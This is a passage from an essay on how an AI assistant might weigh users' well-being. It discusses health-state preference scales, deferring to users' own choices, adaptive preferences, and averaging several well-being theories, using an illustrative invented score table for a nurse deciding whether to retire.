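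The condition would override some people's preferences. MacKay imagines a violinist who would rather be paraplegic than lose the dexterity of her hands, but Hausman's scale ranks paraplegia as the greater limitation. If few people share her view, the results should be similar to those of an ordinary preference survey with the same elicitation method. MacKay is therefore unsure whether switching would be worthwhile for a health agency.

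An assistant advising the violinist has no reason to overrule her just because few people agree with her. The public justification requirement applies to officials who act for the public, so it may not cover a private company's assistant. It is more relevant to a public health service that uses an assistant to decide who gets treatment.

### Letting the user decide

A developer could stop trying to measure what is best for users and let them decide. The developer wouldn't have to accept preference-satisfaction theory to do this. A doctor may believe that a patient is making his own life worse by refusing an operation and still think that the decision is the patient's to make. Alan Williams, the health economist who popularised the QALY, argued on similar grounds that patients' values should count instead of practitioners'.

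Zameska's objection that preferences about health states are not autonomous might seem to apply here too. People generally don't have numerical rankings of health states before an interviewer asks for them, so they answer by predicting how they would feel, which people do badly.

This objection is stronger against surveys than against a patient's decision about his own treatment. A survey respondent may never have thought about life in a wheelchair, whereas the bus driver knows his pain well and has to live with the result of his choice. If a preference deserved no respect whenever it rested on a poor prediction, doctors could disregard many ordinary refusals of surgery.

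When users decide for themselves, the assistant still chooses what to ask, which facts to mention and when to disagree. These choices matter most when a user doesn't know what she wants. Asking the carpenter how she feels from day to day may steer her away from surgery, while asking about her lost work may steer her towards it. Asking about both is fairer, but she may then want to know which matters more.

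Deference is also difficult when people have adapted to bad circumstances. Hersch cites Amartya Sen's examples of a destitute beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife, all of whom might judge that their lives are going well. If the housewife asks for help managing the allowance her husband gives her, a deferential assistant would help her make it last. Without criticising her life, it could also mention that she can open her own bank account. But a developer who trains it to mention this already has some view about what she might be missing.

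The assistant can correct a user's false beliefs, but it can't tell them everything, so it has to judge which facts are relevant. A woman deciding about dialysis may be surprised to learn that patients in one study were in nearly as good a mood as healthy people. That finding should influence her a great deal if she cares most about how she will feel, and much less if she cares most about being free to travel.

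### Combining theories

Another way to avoid choosing a theory is to use several. Laukkonen and colleagues describe four families: hedonic theories, desire theories, objective-list theories, and perfectionist theories, on which people live well by developing virtues and exercising human capacities. They say a comprehensive approach would not choose among them, because the elements support each other, as when virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness.

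That helps when the theories agree. Suppose a 60-year-old nurse can afford to retire but wants to work two more years to help her son buy a house. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for how well each option would turn out for her.

| | Retire now | Work two more years |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 8 | 5 |
| Preference-satisfaction theory | 5 | 8 |
| Objective-list theory | 5 | 6 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **6.0** | **6.3** |
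| **Average with half the weight on hedonism** | **6.5** | **6.0** |

The developer's choice of weights determines the recommendation. Equal weights are not neutral, because the result depends on how the developer counts the theories. Adding perfectionism as a separate theory, for example, would give skill and achievement more influence. It is also unclear whether 8 out of 10 for pleasure is worth as much as 8 out of 10 for satisfied wants. Choosing questionnaires raises the same problem, so the proposal for a long-term well-being mode still faces it, because the proposal names particular scales even though it disclaims any single doctrine.

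If the assistant instead recommended only what every theory favours, it would have nothing to recommend to the nurse. Showing her the separate scores would probably help her more than showing her an average. This resembles what Laukkonen and colleagues call "value-pluralistic scaffolding", in which a system represents several ideas of a good life and reasons about the trade-offs between them. They also acknowledge that when values fundamentally conflict, designing AI is "an inescapable exercise in normative choice".

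Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to make that choice. Some people may want an assistant that simply follows instructions, while others may want one that holds them to their long-term goals. But they also say that preferences are unstable, and they leave open when an assistant may resist what a user says she wants. If the nurse asks in January for help sticking to her plan to retire, and in June for help postponing it, the assistant needs a way to decide which request to follow.

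Letting the nurse set the weights would at least give her control over the recommendation, but if she never changes them, the developer's defaults will determine whether the assistant tells her to retire.
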